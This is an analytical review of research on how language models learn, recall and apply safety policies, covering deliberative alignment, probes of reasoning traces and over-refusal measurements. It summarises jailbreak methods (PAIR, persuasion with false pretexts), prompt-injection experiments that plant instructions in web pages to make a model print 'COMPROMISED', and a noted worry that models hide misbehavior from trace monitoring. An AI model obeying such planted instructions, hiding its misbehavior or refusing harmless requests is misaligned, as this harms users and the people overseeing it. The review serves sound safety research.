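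Much of the difficulty with deeply nested rules seems to lie in working through the conditions rather than recalling them. Untrained Qwen3-32B loses 29 points between one level of nesting and three even when the policy is in its prompt and there is nothing to recall. After SFT, without the policy in its prompt, it loses 42. The other 13 points could reflect missing or garbled branches in the model's memory, or damage that SFT did to its reasoning. Liu and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning can overwrite abilities the stronger model already had, and they got better results when they trained it on its own reasoning instead of theirs.

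Qwen2.5-32B's results are more relevant to what causes the gains. It succeeded 7% of the time before training, with the whole policy in its prompt, and 98% of the time after training, without the policy. Perfect recall would only have given it the same text it had in the prompt, so it must have gained largely a procedure for using the rules, which it learned from the worked examples. It may still have needed to write out the steps in its trace, so this isn't evidence against the value of reasoning.

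Liu and colleagues used the continued pretraining in the table to try to teach the policy more thoroughly before SFT. They had a model sort the rules into facts, required behaviors, simple conditions and complex nested conditions. The model then generated paraphrases of the rules and fewer than 1,000 question-and-answer pairs in total. It also added demonstrations for required behaviors and used data from the databases to simulate scenarios for conditions. The scenarios made up most of the material, with 5,000 for each conditional rule and up to 125,000 for a single policy.

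Continued pretraining helped most when trajectories were scarce. With 1,000 trajectories and one level of nesting, it raised success from 4% to 57% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 3% to 44% for Qwen3-32B. It also narrowed Qwen2.5-32B's gap between shallow and deep rules from 46 points to 14. But the models with continued pretraining saw far more data, so this isn't a fair comparison of methods. Leaving out the simulated scenarios lowered Qwen3-32B's success on the deepest rules from 39% to 32% with 10,000 trajectories, and from 47% to 44% with 30,000. Practice at applying the rules seems to add something beyond learning what they are, though every result comes from a single training run.

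The gains were smaller on τ-bench, where Liu and colleagues had just 282 trajectories for SFT. Qwen3-32B solved 31 of the 115 retail tasks (27.0%) with the policy in its prompt, 27 (23.5%) after SFT, and 33 (28.7%) after continued pretraining and SFT.

### Asking about the rules and changing them

Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B three further tests on the policies with the deepest nesting. In policy referral, the model answers questions about the details of the policy it learned, and another model grades the answers. In policy substitution, the prompt contains an entirely new policy and asks the model to follow that one. In policy override, the identifier stays the same, but the model is told that parts of the policy have changed. An airline might similarly tell its agents that silver members in economy now get only one free bag.

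| | Original tasks | Referral | Substitution | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Untrained, policy in prompt** | 53% | 76% | 53% | 53% |
| **SFT, 30,000 trajectories** | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Continued pretraining and SFT, 1,000 trajectories** | 16% | 59% | 7% | 9% |
| **Continued pretraining and SFT, 30,000 trajectories** | 47% | 13% | 5% | 25% |

After SFT alone, the model completed 36% of the tasks but scored zero on questions about the rules behind them. With continued pretraining, training on more trajectories made the model better at applying the policy but worse at describing it. Liu and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to hard-code solutions to the tasks rather than teach the model to understand the rules.

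They may be right, but the model could also have learned that the identifier always requires a tool call, and so lost the ability to answer ordinary questions that contain it. Its general ability to follow instructions stayed close to the original 44% on a standard benchmark. The decline in referral was avoidable. When the researchers mixed the paraphrases, questions and scenarios into SFT instead of using them beforehand, the model still scored 61% on referral with 30,000 trajectories and completed 42% of the tasks. So reciting a policy and applying it don't compete, but a model can lose one ability while training improves the other.

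Quizzing can understate explicit recall as well as overstate it. A model that scores zero on referral may still state the rules in its traces, because the trajectories taught it to write out its reasoning while working on a task, not to answer direct questions about the rules.

In the substitution test, the prompt contains everything the model needs, and untrained Qwen3-32B succeeded 53% of the time. After SFT it never exceeded 2%, however many trajectories it was trained on. Override is harder in one respect, because the model must combine the announced changes with what it remembers of the rest of the policy. Its 47% success rate on the original tasks is therefore a rough ceiling for override, where it reached 25% with continued pretraining and 0% without.

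Behavior mostly failed to follow the changed rules, as the disposition explanation predicts if training has fixed a procedure that new text can hardly change. But a model that recites its old policy in the trace and obeys it would also fail these tests. The traces would distinguish the two possibilities, because only the model that recites its policy would state the outdated rule before acting on it. Liu and colleagues report only success rates, so we can't tell which happened, or even whether the wrong answers followed the old policy.

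## What changes when the policy is put back in the prompt

Specification-reasoning training removes the policy from the prompt, so the trained model has to rely on what it learned of the policy during training. A researcher can reverse this by putting the text back in the prompt. Suppose a policy allows a model to explain how two medicines interact but not to suggest doses for getting high, and the model refuses to answer a nurse's question about an interaction. Restoring the text should change the response if the model has misremembered the rule as a ban on the whole subject, but should change little if training has made it likely to refuse any question about drugs.

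The full test takes four measurements, ideally on two copies of a model that differ only in this training.

| | No policy in the prompt | Policy in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrained model** | How the model behaves by default | What the text achieves on its own |
| **Trained model** | What training achieves without the text | What the text adds to training |

The most useful comparison is between the untrained model with the policy in its prompt and the trained model without it. If the trained model behaves better, it has probably learned something besides the policy's text, as Qwen2.5-32B did with CC-Gen's policies.

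Adding the policy to the trained model's prompt shows how much its faulty memory of the policy hurts its performance. If the addition doesn't change the model's behavior, the researcher can alter one of the policy's rules. A model with a fixed disposition will partly ignore the alteration. The override and substitution tests on Qwen3-32B used this method, and the trained models mostly failed them.

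Putting a policy in the prompt can make a model more cautious without telling it anything it didn't know, so a careful experiment would also try a vague warning of the same length. A model can also misapply a rule that is in the prompt, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with the baggage allowance. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested 10 frontier models and 5 guard models (classifiers that judge whether content breaks a policy) on policies supplied in the prompt. All were far from reliable, especially when rules depended on one another or defined new concepts. An error that persists when the policy is put back in the prompt may therefore be a misapplied rule, so it doesn't prove that the model has a disposition to make that error.

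### Three of the four measurements on the same models

In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) started from a general safety policy based on a risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute. GPT-5.4 wrote requests that violate the policy, and the researchers kept those where the policy changed the model's response most. They then used a form of context distillation, in which the student answers without the policy and a copy of the model with the policy in its prompt scores each next word. Training pulls the student's probabilities towards the copy's and doesn't require the student to cite a rule.

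Each cell in the table gives the average ASR on four benchmarks, followed by the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered in full.

| | Untrained, no policy | Untrained, policy in prompt | Trained, no policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | 19.3% / 92.0% | 8.2% / 68.8% | 4.7% / 90.0% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 31.5% / 94.4% | 19.3% / 85.2% | 7.0% / 88.8% |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | 23.9% / 96.4% | 7.5% / 82.4% | 3.0% / 90.4% |
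| **Qwen3-4B** | 29.1% / 94.8% | 11.4% / 71.2% | 5.6% / 87.6% |

All four trained models complied with fewer harmful requests, and answered more harmless ones, than their untrained versions did with the policy in the prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, adding the policy to the prompt without training cut the attack success rate by 12 points, while training cut it by 25. If a recalled policy works no better than one in the prompt, perfect recall could explain at most half of the gain from training. For the other three models, the limit is 75% to 79%, though the true share could be close to zero for all four.

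Putting the policy in the prompt may not help a model as much as recalling it does. A model that recalls one relevant clause just before deciding might use it better than a model that has to find the clause in a long prompt. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) describes a method that inserts safety rules near the end of the model's reasoning, followed by an audit against the whole specification. This method reduced violations, so the position of the text may matter as well as its content.

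The student can surpass the copy it learns from partly because the copy's weights are a running average of the student's, so the copy gets safer too. The result on harmless requests may have a different cause. Every training request violated the policy, so the student was never trained to imitate the copy's excessive caution on harmless ones.

Wu and colleagues also tried RL with a grader that reads the policy, much like the last stage of deliberative alignment. This lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ASR to 7.5%, but the model then answered only 82.0% of the harmless requests. They don't report results for any trained model with the policy back in its prompt. Restoring the policy could have helped, since the distilled Qwen2.5-7B still complied with 15.4% of the requests in Fortress, a set of adversarial prompts about public safety and national security.

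### Detailed rules and worked cases

Which text goes into the prompt also matters. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a long list of safety rules with a brief instruction and example cases. The idea comes from law, where statutes set out general rules and precedents show how courts have applied them.

In one experiment, they put each text in the prompt with an instruction to reason about safety before answering. In another, they used SFT to train models on about 500 harmful requests, with traces written by a model that had one of the texts in its prompt, and then tested the trained models without any text. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on StrongREJECT under two attacks. In PAIR, another model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. PAP uses persuasion, here with a false pretext.

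| | Untrained, no text | Untrained, rules in prompt | Untrained, cases in prompt | Trained on rules, no text | Trained on cases, no text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B, PAIR** | 44% | 78% | 72% | 38% | 30% |
| **Llama-3-8B, PAP** | 19% | 62% | 56% | 15% | 12% |
| **Deepthought-8B, PAIR** | 84% | 56% | 48% | 80% | 79% |
| **Deepthought-8B, PAP** | 49% | 27% | 20% | 40% | 31% |

The two models responded in opposite ways. Putting the rules in Llama's prompt made it much easier to attack, while training it on traces that cited such rules made it slightly harder to attack. If training worked only by making the rules available again, it should also have made Llama easier to attack. Filtering could explain part of the difference, because GPT-4o had removed poor reasoning from the rule-based training data.

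With Deepthought-8B, a reasoning model, putting the rules in the prompt cut successful PAIR attacks by 28 points, but training on the rules cut them by only 4. A model like this might benefit a great deal from having the rules in its prompt after training, but Jin and colleagues didn't test that.

We can't attribute Llama's results with the rules in the prompt to the rules alone, because the untrained model without any added text also had no instruction to reason about safety. Both versions with that instruction did worse under attack, so the instruction may have caused the decline. The comparison between rules and cases is fairer, and the cases led to a lower ASR than the rules did for all three models tested, including Llama-3-70B, with and without attacks.

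Detailed rules also made all three models less helpful on XSTest. Jin and colleagues suggest that the rules drew the models' attention to alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company, and away from dangers the rules didn't cover. Training on either kind of trace reduced helpfulness less than the prompts did, and case-based training reduced it less than rule-based training. SFT on a fixed refusal with no reasoning gave a lower ASR than rule-based training in every test, but the resulting models refused many harmless requests.

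Jin and colleagues then developed CADA, which uses RL with the brief instruction and cases. A response that complies with a harmful request scores −1, a bare refusal scores 0, and a refusal with any reasoning scores 1. After training on 500 requests, Llama-3-8B's ASR under PAIR was 20%, and its rate of answering harmless requests rose slightly, from 88.0% to 89.1%. The reward doesn't depend on whether the trace cites a rule or reasons correctly, so the gain didn't require rewarding accurate recall. But CADA changes the training method as well as the text, and no version applies the same RL to the detailed rules.

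Long rules don't always hurt. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used training documents to teach specifications to Qwen models before fine-tuning the models. Expanding five core rules into many subrules reduced misbehavior in agent scenarios, as did explaining the reasons behind the rules. Jin and colleagues' results may therefore apply more to small models with a long list in the prompt, or with few training examples, than to detailed policies in general.

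### A comparison from Harvard's CS 2881R

An experiment for CS 2881R, Boaz Barak's AI alignment course at Harvard, tested all four combinations, but the two models it used differ in more than their safety training. One was DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, which learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 and had no extensive safety training. The other was RealSafe-R1-8B, whose safety training was inspired by deliberative alignment.

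The author wrote three system prompts: a "minimal" one of a few sentences, a list of eight principles, and about thirty lines of rules. Each model answered with no system prompt and with every combination of the three, for eight configurations in all. Each run used 400 prompts from OR-Bench, half of them toxic and half harmless but borderline, plus 100 questions from MMLU-Pro to check general ability. The author ran everything three times with fresh samples.

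With a suitable prompt, the DeepSeek model came within 5% of RealSafe's refusal rate on toxic requests, while refusing about half as many of the hard harmless requests as RealSafe and a tenth to a fifth as many of the ordinary ones. RealSafe refused 98% to 100% of the hard harmless requests, and the system prompts affected its over-refusal much less than the DeepSeek model's.

The experiment used the author's own prompts, not the policy from RealSafe's training, so it didn't test putting that policy back. Most of the rules in those prompts covered what to refuse, and none of the prompts targeted over-refusal, which the author suggested as a next step. These limits weaken the evidence for what looks like a disposition that text can hardly shift.

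The author's main caveat is that RealSafe started from Llama-3.1-8B and the DeepSeek model from Qwen3-8B, so some of the differences may not come from safety training. Refusal rates on harmless requests also varied a lot between runs, and the author did no significance tests. A limit on response length often cut the DeepSeek model off before it could answer the MMLU-Pro questions, which makes the two models' general ability hard to compare.

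The minimal prompt contained almost no rules, yet it made the DeepSeek model refuse harmless requests more often than the principles or the rules did. This supports the worry that text can act as a mere warning. With the same prompts, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also refused both toxic and harmless requests more often, but the minimal prompt no longer stood out.

### One policy in the weights and another in the prompt

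*Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's rules between its weights and its prompt. The model, PACT, is Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on about 573,000 examples. Its weights hold a global policy on critical risks such as terrorism and child abuse, and its prompt holds a user policy on less serious risks. The user policy assigns each type of risk one of three actions: comply, guide the user towards something constructive, or refuse.

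In PACT's trace, the model first checks a request against the global policy. If it finds a critical risk, it guides or refuses without consulting the user policy. Otherwise, it looks up the relevant category in the user policy and takes the action listed there. Some training examples had prompts written to permit a critical risk, and the correct response was to refuse.

To test which policy the model followed, the researchers wrote 5,361 requests in five risk categories absent from PACT's training. They randomly told the model either to comply with each request or to guide the user elsewhere, so a model that ignored the prompt couldn't do well under both instructions. The scores below run from −1 to 1 and are higher for responses that are helpful and fit the user policy. The last column covers requests that PACT's global check flagged as critical even though the prompt permitted them.

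| | Told to comply | Told to guide | Critical risk permitted by the prompt: safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PACT** | 0.885 | 0.228 | 99.4% |
| **gpt-oss-20b** | 0.541 | 0.309 | 89.3% |
| **gpt-oss-120b** | 0.486 | 0.309 | 96.9% |

So PACT followed the global policy trained into its weights where the researchers wanted it to, and the prompt considerably influenced its responses elsewhere. PACT followed this policy less reliably on CoSApien, a much smaller test set, where 83.3% of its responses to critical requests that the prompt permitted were safe. PACT was specifically trained to resist such permissions, so this shows that developers can build a policy that prompt text won't override, but not that deliberative alignment produces one unintentionally.

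The gpt-oss-20b results bear more directly on that question, because OpenAI trained this model with deliberative alignment. It mostly stayed safe when the prompt permitted a critical risk, as we'd expect if its training outweighed the prompt. On less serious requests, it seems to have followed the permission only some of the time. But Si and colleagues don't report how it responds to the same requests without any permission, so we can't tell how much the permission changed its responses.

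A version of PACT trained to reason in the ordinary way, without naming a risk category and looking up the action, averaged 0.234 for following the user policy, compared with 0.557 for the standard version. Its safety score under the global policy was 92.7%, compared with 95.9% for the standard version and 70.8% for the original Qwen3-8B, so it kept about 87% of the safety gain. In this model, an explicit lookup step mattered a great deal for rules in the prompt but fairly little for rules in the weights. However, safety scores near 100% leave less room for a difference, and the two versions differed in training as well as in their reasoning traces.

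### Models that read their policy each time

The two gpt-oss-safeguard models never have to recall a policy because the developer always supplies it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes them as fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss. In an internal test, each model received several policies in the prompt and scored a point only if it classified a text correctly under all of them. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3%, against 32.5% for the gpt-oss model it came from and 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking. Since every model had the policies, training can improve how a model uses a policy it doesn't have to recall. OpenAI reports no classification results without the policies in the prompt.

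OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform the safeguard models, which classify content by reasoning from written rules.

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) removed policy text from the prompt. They tested Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, with and without reasoning, and DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to judge content under supplied policies. When they removed the whole policy, both models judged almost everything safe, and accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points. They then removed only the rule that an unsafe text had violated, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases without reasoning and 82% with reasoning, compared with only 36% for DynaGuard-8B.

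DynaGuard's verdicts thus depended on having a list of rules, but often not on which rules were in it. Li, Zhao and Xiao conclude that training on policies had weakened DynaGuard's ability to reason about them. That is plausible, but DynaGuard is also a different and larger model, and they didn't test it before that training. *SingGuard* (2026) tries to prevent the problem by training on the same content under different policies and recomputing the correct verdict for each. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses a similar approach for images. Its tests pair each image with between seven and eight policies on average, and existing models were brittle when the policy changed.

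### The missing measurements for frontier models

For frontier models trained with deliberative alignment, most of the four-way comparison is missing. OpenAI's announcement of the method gives results for the trained o1, but not for the helpful-only model it started from. OpenAI put the policy in that model's prompt to generate training data, so it had many responses from a model that could read the policy but hadn't yet been trained on it. The announcement doesn't include how often those responses violated the policy.

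There also seem to be no published violation rates for o1, o3 or GPT-5 with their own safety policy put back in the prompt, or with one of its clauses changed. The closest figure, 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, measures how well the model classifies other people's text, not how the model itself behaves. OpenAI could make all of these measurements without training anything new, but outside researchers would need the helpful-only model and the internal policies.

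## Whether reasoning before the answer changes the decision

A recalled rule can improve an answer only if the text of the reasoning trace can change what the model does next. Ri and colleagues tested this on four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful requests (2,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and 500 requests from Fortress) and 2,885 harmless ones, most of which look risky.

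GPT-OSS-20B matters most here. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) confirms that OpenAI used deliberative alignment to teach both models to refuse disallowed content and resist jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) adds that the company aimed to align them with its Model Spec, using SFT and RL similar to o4-mini's.

In the same announcement, OpenAI states that it put no direct supervision on the models' reasoning traces. Taken literally, that would rule out the SFT stage of deliberative alignment, in which a model imitates traces that discuss the policy. But OpenAI says it worries that pressure on traces teaches models to hide misbehavior, so the statement may mean only that OpenAI didn't grade traces during RL, as with o1. GPT-OSS-20B is the closest open-weight comparison to o1, but we therefore can't be sure that it learned to cite policy in the same way.

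### Predicting the decision before the reasoning starts

Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. The probe's input was the hidden state at the first token (piece of text) of each trace. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that a language model computes for each token.

The probe's AUROC is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen refused request as more likely to be refused than a randomly chosen answered one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. On requests held out from its training, the probe scored between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model and the set of requests. Its yes-or-no predictions had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers) of 76% to 88%. A second probe that had only the first token's text did little better than chance.

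So a model's internal state contains a good deal of information about its eventual answer before it has written any reasoning. But this doesn't show that the model has already decided. A teacher who knows a pupil well can predict which long-division problems the pupil will get right, yet the pupil would still get fewer right without pencil and paper. In symbols, if s is the hidden state and t is a possible trace:

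P(refuse | s) = Σ P(t | s) × P(refuse | s, t), summed over all traces t

The left-hand side is close to 1 whenever nearly every trace the model might write leads to a refusal, even if the model would comply without a trace. The recall explanation also predicts an early signal, because a model has to recognise that a request is about weapons before it can recall the rule on weapons.

The probe may also have benefited from differences between the datasets. GPT-OSS-20B refused 58.1% of the harmless requests from OR-Bench but only 3.0% of those from CoCoNot, another dataset. A probe that had only learned to recognise the style of CoCoNot's requests would therefore predict many of the model's answers correctly. The text-only probe used just the first token of the trace, so a classifier trained on the text of the requests would have been a useful check.

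Another experiment by Ri and colleagues shows that the early signal doesn't fix the model's decision. After the model had read the request, they began its trace with SAFEPATH's phrase about thinking about safety first. Olmo's ASR fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, although the request and the model's initial processing of it were unchanged. Its ORR rose from 21.2% to 49.1%, so the phrase seems mainly to have made the model more cautious. The phrase had much less effect on GPT-OSS-20B, whose ASR fell from 26.5% to 22.5% and ORR rose from 44.9% to 48.8%.

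Ri and colleagues acknowledge that an early signal isn't a failure in itself, because some requests are clear enough to need no deliberation. They cite work on ordinary reasoning problems in which early hidden states often revealed the final answer to easy questions but were much less informative on hard ones. Borderline safety requests could be like the hard questions, and recalling the exact wording of a rule should help most with those requests.

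### How early the outcome settles

To find out when the outcome stops changing, the researchers generated eight traces for each request and cut each one off after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They then generated eight answers from each partial trace. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, then:

Continuation variance = average of 4q(1 − q) over the traces

The variance is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. If every answer were a coin flip, the variance would average 0.875. After 20% of the trace, the variance was already below 0.2 for all four models, and it fell further as the partial traces got longer. Ri and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly continues in the direction set at its start.

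An average of nearly 0.2 means that some decisions remain open. Almost every partial trace could lead to roughly a 95-to-5 split, or about a fifth could lead to an even split while the rest lead to a settled decision.

A bigger problem with using this measure to show that later reasoning doesn't matter is that it compares the answers from one partial trace with each other, not with the answers the model gives after it finishes reasoning. Suppose a model refuses all eight times after a fifth of its trace and complies all eight times after the whole trace. The variance is 0 at both points, even though the rest of the trace reversed the decision.

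Ri and colleagues partly fill this gap with another experiment, in which they stopped the traces at different lengths, made the models answer at once, and measured the overall ASR and ORR. With longer traces, Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse both more often. Forcing the models to continue past the natural end of their reasoning changed little. Later reasoning therefore changes some decisions, but mostly by raising or lowering a model's general willingness to answer.

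The first fifth of a trace may also be where explicit recall happens. A model that writes short traces could identify the request and state the rule in its first sentence or two, and then only elaborate. Cutting traces at 20% therefore can't distinguish a decision based on a rule stated early from one made before the model stated any rule.

### Turning the reasoning off

Switching reasoning off avoids this problem because it also removes any early recall. In that comparison, 70% to 97% of requests kept the same majority verdict over 32 answers, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful or harmless.

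No model improved on both measures when it reasoned. Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi-4-Reasoning became more willing to answer both kinds of request. GPT-OSS-20B became less willing, so its ASR improved and its ORR got worse. Ri and colleagues repeated the comparison with a lenient measure that counted any change in the refusal rate, even if it didn't change the majority verdict. Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception on this measure, but the overall pattern remained.

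The high share of unchanged verdicts is less informative than it looks. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful requests, so in most cases there was no refusal to attribute to reasoning. At the other end of the range, the verdict changed on 30% of requests, which is a large effect.

GPT-OSS-20B's result is more interesting because this model learned a policy and its reasoning did make it refuse more harmful requests. But its ORR also rose. We'd expect ORR to stay about the same if the model were applying the policy accurately, so the rise looks more like general caution. Alternatively, OpenAI's policy may be stricter than the benchmarks, in which case a model that applied it correctly would refuse some requests that the benchmarks count as harmless. Testing this would require comparing the refused requests with OpenAI's internal policies.

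The unfamiliar format may also have contributed, since OpenAI trained GPT-OSS to reason at low, medium and high effort, and none of these settings turns reasoning off. There is also no version of GPT-OSS-20B without the safety training to compare it with.

### When a trace changes direction

Some traces appear to deliberate, leaning towards refusal, then towards compliance, and perhaps back again. To test whether these shifts matter, Ri and colleagues generated four traces for each of 500 requests and had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. All three labellers agreed on 64.4% of the segments in a sample and disagreed completely on only 1.3%.

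Between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one change of stance. For each change, the researchers cut the trace just before and just after it and generated 100 answers from each version. Between 71% and 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on how often the model refused. About three quarters happened when the outcome was already nearly certain, with the model refusing at most 5% or at least 95% of the time. When a change had a significant effect, it moved the answer in the expected direction 87% to 98% of the time.

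The averages per trace reveal a difference between the models.

| | Changes of stance per trace | Changes with a significant effect | Share with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
| **Olmo-3-7B-Think** | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% |
| **Phi-4-Reasoning** | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% |
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% |

GPT-OSS-20B changed direction least often, but its changes were the most likely to affect its answer. Deliberative alignment might have taught it to connect its reasoning more closely to its answer. However, the models differ in many other ways, and GPT-OSS-20B still had the fewest changes per trace that affected the answer.

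The test can miss real effects. With 100 answers in each condition, a rise in refusals from 50% to 60% would normally not be statistically significant. The test also cannot show much when a model already refuses almost every time.

More importantly for explicit recall, the analysis covers only traces that switch between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. A trace might restate the request neutrally, cite a rule and then refuse. The citation may have caused the refusal, but the analysis excludes this trace because its stance never switches. The results are therefore good evidence that much of the apparent wavering in traces does not affect the decision, but much weaker evidence about the effect of rules that a model states once and then follows.

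### Models that are safer without reasoning

In three of Ri and colleagues' four models, reasoning made harmful compliance more common. The effect is much stronger in the smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the traces of its R1 model. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested these models with their usual reasoning, with an empty trace, with a one-sentence trace about not needing to think much, and with reasoning that was made to continue whenever it would have ended. The table shows the percentage of safe responses.

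| | Usual reasoning | Empty trace | One sentence | Extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-7B, StrongREJECT** | 36.4% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 42.2% |
| **R1-7B, WildJailbreak** | 49.6% | 89.2% | 64.0% | 52.0% |
| **R1-70B, StrongREJECT** | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |
| **R1-70B, WildJailbreak** | 67.2% | 98.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |

Part of the advantage of an empty trace comes from the scoring. Jiang and colleagues judged the trace and the answer together, so a model that wrote something dangerous in its trace and then refused could count as unsafe. A model with an empty trace can't fail this way. When they judged the answer separately, it was safe in 63.5% of responses on StrongREJECT and 57.1% on WildJailbreak, averaged over R1 models of all sizes. The scores with an empty trace are still far higher, so most of the improvement seems to be in the answers themselves.

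Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models have a strong safety instinct that their reasoning can override. R1-70B started from a Llama model that already had safety training, and a judge model more often rated the Llama model's responses as the safer of the two. An empty reasoning trace may bring back some of the earlier behavior. But the experiment didn't measure over-refusal, and Ri and colleagues' results suggest that switching off reasoning can also make a model refuse more harmless requests.

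Oddly, extended reasoning also made the models safer. Jiang and colleagues think the extra text gave the models a chance to reconsider a dangerous line of thought. If so, the amount of reasoning matters less than what the model does with it. DeepSeek's models had learned to imitate R1's traces rather than traces that consult a safety policy, so their results don't show what a policy-trained model would do.

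#### Losing the refusal at the end

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to recognise the hidden states that come just before a refusal and applied it at every point in the traces of reasoning models. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score on harmful requests rose, stayed high for most of the trace, and then dropped sharply in the last few tokens, around the marker that ends the reasoning. Better-aligned models, including Phi-4-Reasoning and a reasoning version of Qwen3, showed little or no drop.

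Yin and colleagues interpret the high score as an intention to refuse. But their refusal examples came from harmful requests and their other examples from ordinary conversations, so the probe may partly detect a harmful topic. The safer conclusion is that these models detect the harm and then fail to refuse.

The drop was caused by a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier text to the current position, which lowered the refusal score. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also reduced the drop and led to more refusals.

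This may help explain why Ri and colleagues found that the hidden states of eventual refusals and eventual compliant answers were easy to tell apart at the start and end of the trace, but hard to tell apart in the middle. They measured the distance between the two groups relative to the variation within each. The same pattern appeared in two of DeepSeek's distilled models. If a model's hidden states still represent the harm of a request halfway through the trace, even when it is going to comply, they would look much like those of a model that is going to refuse.

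For specification-reasoning training, the drop in refusal score means that recall may not be enough. A model could state the right rule, recognize that a request breaks it, and still comply because its reasoning trace fails to guide its answer. Training could then make the model safer by strengthening the trace's effect on the answer, without teaching it anything new about the policy. Yin and colleagues found that this can take very little data. When they fine-tuned two R1 models on only the 700 examples with the largest drop in refusal score, the attack success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 32.0% to 5.0% for the 8B model and from 31.2% to 3.0% for the 7B model. Training on all 40,000 examples lowered the rates to 2.5% and 1.0%, respectively.

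#### Training the decision to come first

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, address the same weakness, that reasoning can undermine safety, by training a model to decide whether to refuse before it reasons. Their method, PreSafe, first records which requests a safer model refuses. The safer model can be the same model with its reasoning switched off. A small classifier learns to predict these refusals, and its predictions serve as targets for the reasoning model's hidden states before the trace begins. SFT also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests directly and to reason as usual about harmless ones.

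PreSafe lowered the ASR on WildJailbreak from 51.2–64.4% to 14.0–24.8% across six models. Much of this reduction came from the early targets. For R1-7B, SFT without them left the ASR at 53.6%, compared with 18.8% for the full method. The difference was smaller on StrongREJECT, where the ASR was 11.2% without the early targets and 5.4% with the full method.

The models did not become much more cautious with ordinary requests. They refused 4.0% to 16.8% of harmless requests before training and 7.0% to 13.8% afterwards. But Chen and colleagues took these requests from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The requests are probably much easier than the risky-looking ones that Ri and colleagues used.

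PreSafe shows that training can produce a large safety gain without any policy recall, because the model learns to decide before it writes anything. This makes the disposition explanation more plausible, but it doesn't show that deliberative alignment works the same way. Chen and colleagues trained for an early decision on purpose, whereas OpenAI trained its models to discuss the policy first.

### When more reasoning helps

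OpenAI's own experiments suggest the opposite. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how much the models reasoned. In one group of tasks, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, or add 1 to the correct answer. In another task, the model looked up facts on a web page where the attacker had planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED".

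More reasoning generally made these attacks less successful, often bringing the success rate close to zero. In some cases the success rate rose at first, apparently because the model needed a minimum amount of reasoning to understand what the attacker wanted. The researchers hadn't trained the models against the attacks or told them what to expect, so the extra reasoning itself seems to have helped.

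However, these tasks mostly have simple, unambiguous rules, and many put the rule in the prompt. StrongREJECT's harmful requests are a closer comparison, because the models had to rely on what they had learned about OpenAI's policies in training. An attack program that repeatedly reworded these requests often found a version that the model could answer without clearly violating the policy. In some of these settings, more reasoning didn't lower the attack's success rate. Zaremba and colleagues note that even human graders often disagree about such cases. For example, they may disagree about whether an answer about plagiarism gives only general information or enough detail to help someone cheat.

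They list four requirements for a model to respond safely under attack: it can separate instructions from other text, a specification exists, the model knows the specification, and it can apply it to unfamiliar cases. They claim evidence only for the fourth. They count a model as knowing the specification if it has a copy in the prompt, has memorised the text, or can label requests as the specification would. The last doesn't require explicit recall, so reasoning could help a model apply a policy that it never states.

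*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) could reconcile the conflicting results. It proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the components of an attack resemble the model's training data, and its experiments found larger gains in models that were already more robust. This would fit the evidence here fairly well, since reasoning lowered the ASR of GPT-OSS-20B, the most robust of Ri and colleagues' four models, and raised it in the other three. Safety training might therefore shift reasoning from helping a model comply to helping it refuse. This is little more than a hypothesis, though, because only one model in the comparison was deliberatively aligned. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why GPT-OSS-20B refused more harmless requests too.

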